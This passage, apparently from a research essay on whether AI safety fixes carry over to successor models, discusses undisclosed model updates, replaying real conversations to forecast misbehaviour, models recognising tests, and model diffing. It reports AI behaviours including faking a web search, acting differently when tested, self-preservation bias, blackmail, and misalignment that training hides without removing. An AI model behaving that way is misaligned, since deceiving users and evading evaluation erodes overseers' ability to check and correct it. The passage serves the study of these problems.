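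But a low TRACE score would be weak evidence that a fix works. The score uses the average distance between outputs, which would hardly change if the successor behaved badly in one conversation in 10,000. The bound also requires similar inputs to have similar losses, but one added sentence can change how a language model responds to a whole task.

### Whether outsiders know which model they are testing

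To compare a predecessor with its successor, we need to know which of them produced each response, and people outside the company often cannot verify this. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how nine companies that offer access to their own models document changes after release:

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Give versioned or dated names to models | 9 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
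| Name the exact version that they tested | 1 of 9 |
| Let outsiders confirm that the model in use is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic is the company that names the tested version, but Abraham and Bucknall count this as only partial because some of the company's reported results come from other internal versions.

A provider can also replace a model without changing its name. Over 19 months, "deepseek-chat" referred to a series of different models, with ten documented releases. Hidden instructions, filters and the rules that route requests between models can change too, so an outsider who detects a change in behaviour may be unable to tell whether the model itself has changed. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

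These findings come from public documents and ordinary access at one point in time. One person assigned the scores, though a co-author checked the evidence for them. The study shows that outsiders usually have to take a company's word that a published safety result applies to the model they are using, but it does not show how often companies make undisclosed changes.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change should trigger disclosure. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a public log entry. They also propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest. Part of this is clearly feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, which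 lets evaluators check that they are using the same version as before.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

A useful test gives a result that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. A good first test is to run both models on the inputs where the predecessor failed before the fix. If the successor fails on inputs that the fixed predecessor now handles well, changed circumstances cannot fully explain the failure. But success on these inputs is weaker evidence of how the successor will behave in general use.

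Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour with a random sample of ordinary use at OpenAI. They took recent conversations with an older model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. The frequency of 13 types of disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change for 12 of them, while the prompts chosen for misbehaviour predicted it for 7, about as well as a coin toss.

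In the notation of the previous section, the replay estimates

Σ_x p(x|old) p(unwanted action|x, new)

If the replay is realistic, the successor's misbehaviour rate on the predecessor's conversations differs from the predecessor's rate because the responses changed, and from the successor's rate in actual use because the circumstances changed. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of circumstances for GPT-5.4 by replaying its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2. Changing the conversations altered the rate of each type of misbehaviour by at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments.

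The replay's forecasts can be seriously wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2. The replay was closer to the actual rate than a forecast of no change for only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour. It was more useful in the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer forecast in 8 of them.

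The replay has a major advantage over ordinary tests because it is hard to recognise as a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A replay is therefore much less likely to show the fall in detection from 90% to 30% in the earlier example.

Replays are least informative about new tasks outside the range of the fix. If the new model can manage servers and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain little or no server work. Replays can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

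Access to data is another limit. OpenAI notes that the most informative evidence about its newest models' behaviour often comes from private data that only the developer has. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, their predictions of which of two models would behave better were correct 64% of the time. This is better than chance but would be a weak basis for reusing a fix.

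If a realistic replay is impossible, researchers can make the signs of a test stronger or weaker. If the model behaves worse when the signs are weaker, the usual test may have a low detection rate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four advanced models working as coding assistants. How reassuring this is depends on whether the models would have behaved the same way outside a test.

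*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model for which how often it produced a particular marker depended strongly on whether the prompt presented the task as a test. Stating that the task was not an evaluation cut the marker's frequency to nearly zero, but stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A prompt that only mentions deployment may therefore not stop the model from suspecting a test.

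Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs of recognizing a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for two models and found no increase in their measured self-preservation bias, which is some evidence that test recognition had not lowered their original scores. The method was not feasible for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which showed the most awareness of being tested, so its low bias score could reflect either a weak bias or recognition of the test.

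Comparing the internal activity of two models, called model diffing, could in principle reveal differences that no black-box test can. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a method that found the relevant internal change in all ten models that researchers had altered by narrow training, and no change between two identical copies. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word, which can reveal a hidden training objective even in text unrelated to it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends model diffing to models with different designs, which a model and its successor may have.

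For now, these methods seem better at suggesting what to test than at confirming that a fix still works. A planted change from narrow training is probably easier to find than one change among the thousands that separate two major releases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the features these methods extract may not faithfully represent what is in the model. Access to a model's internals may not be necessary for finding broad differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that having a language model describe the differences between two models' responses worked about as well as a method based on internal features.

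### Can developers skip the diagnosis and retest the fix?

A developer deciding whether to reuse a fix mostly doesn't need this diagnosis. They can test the fix again on the successor, and if it works, it doesn't matter whether the situations or the dispositions have changed. The test in the cost example is such a retest, and Bakman and colleagues' theorem is a reason to run one after every update. Li and colleagues likewise propose their benchmark as a regression test, a routine check that a new version has not lost something the old one had.

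But a retest covers only the situations the developer chooses, and choosing them well requires part of the diagnosis. The developer has to know how the successor's work differs from the predecessor's to include server tasks as well as office tasks. A retest can also mislead if it covers only some of the familiar situations. Ford and colleagues report that attacks on the newer GPT model succeeded less often with text-only prompts but more often with prompts that included images. A retest with text alone would have suggested that the model had become safer.

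Reusing the old test is especially risky if the fix was built around it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like those in an evaluation can make misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A successor that inherits this kind of fix may also pass because the training resembled the test. The developer should therefore keep some scenarios out of training and retest on those.

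A retest also needs about 3,000 runs without a failure for a developer to be 95% confident that the rate of unwanted behaviour is below 0.1%. This bound applies only to situations like those in the test, and only if the new model behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

If the retest fails, the developer needs to diagnose the shift after all. An assistant that deletes files only during server work needs training that covers server work. If it has also started deleting files during office work, more server examples may not help, and the developer has to find out what changed in the successor's training. A quick first test is to run the predecessor, with its fix, on the failed cases. If the predecessor fails at the same rate, the fix probably never covered those cases, and if it behaves well, the successor's responses have changed.
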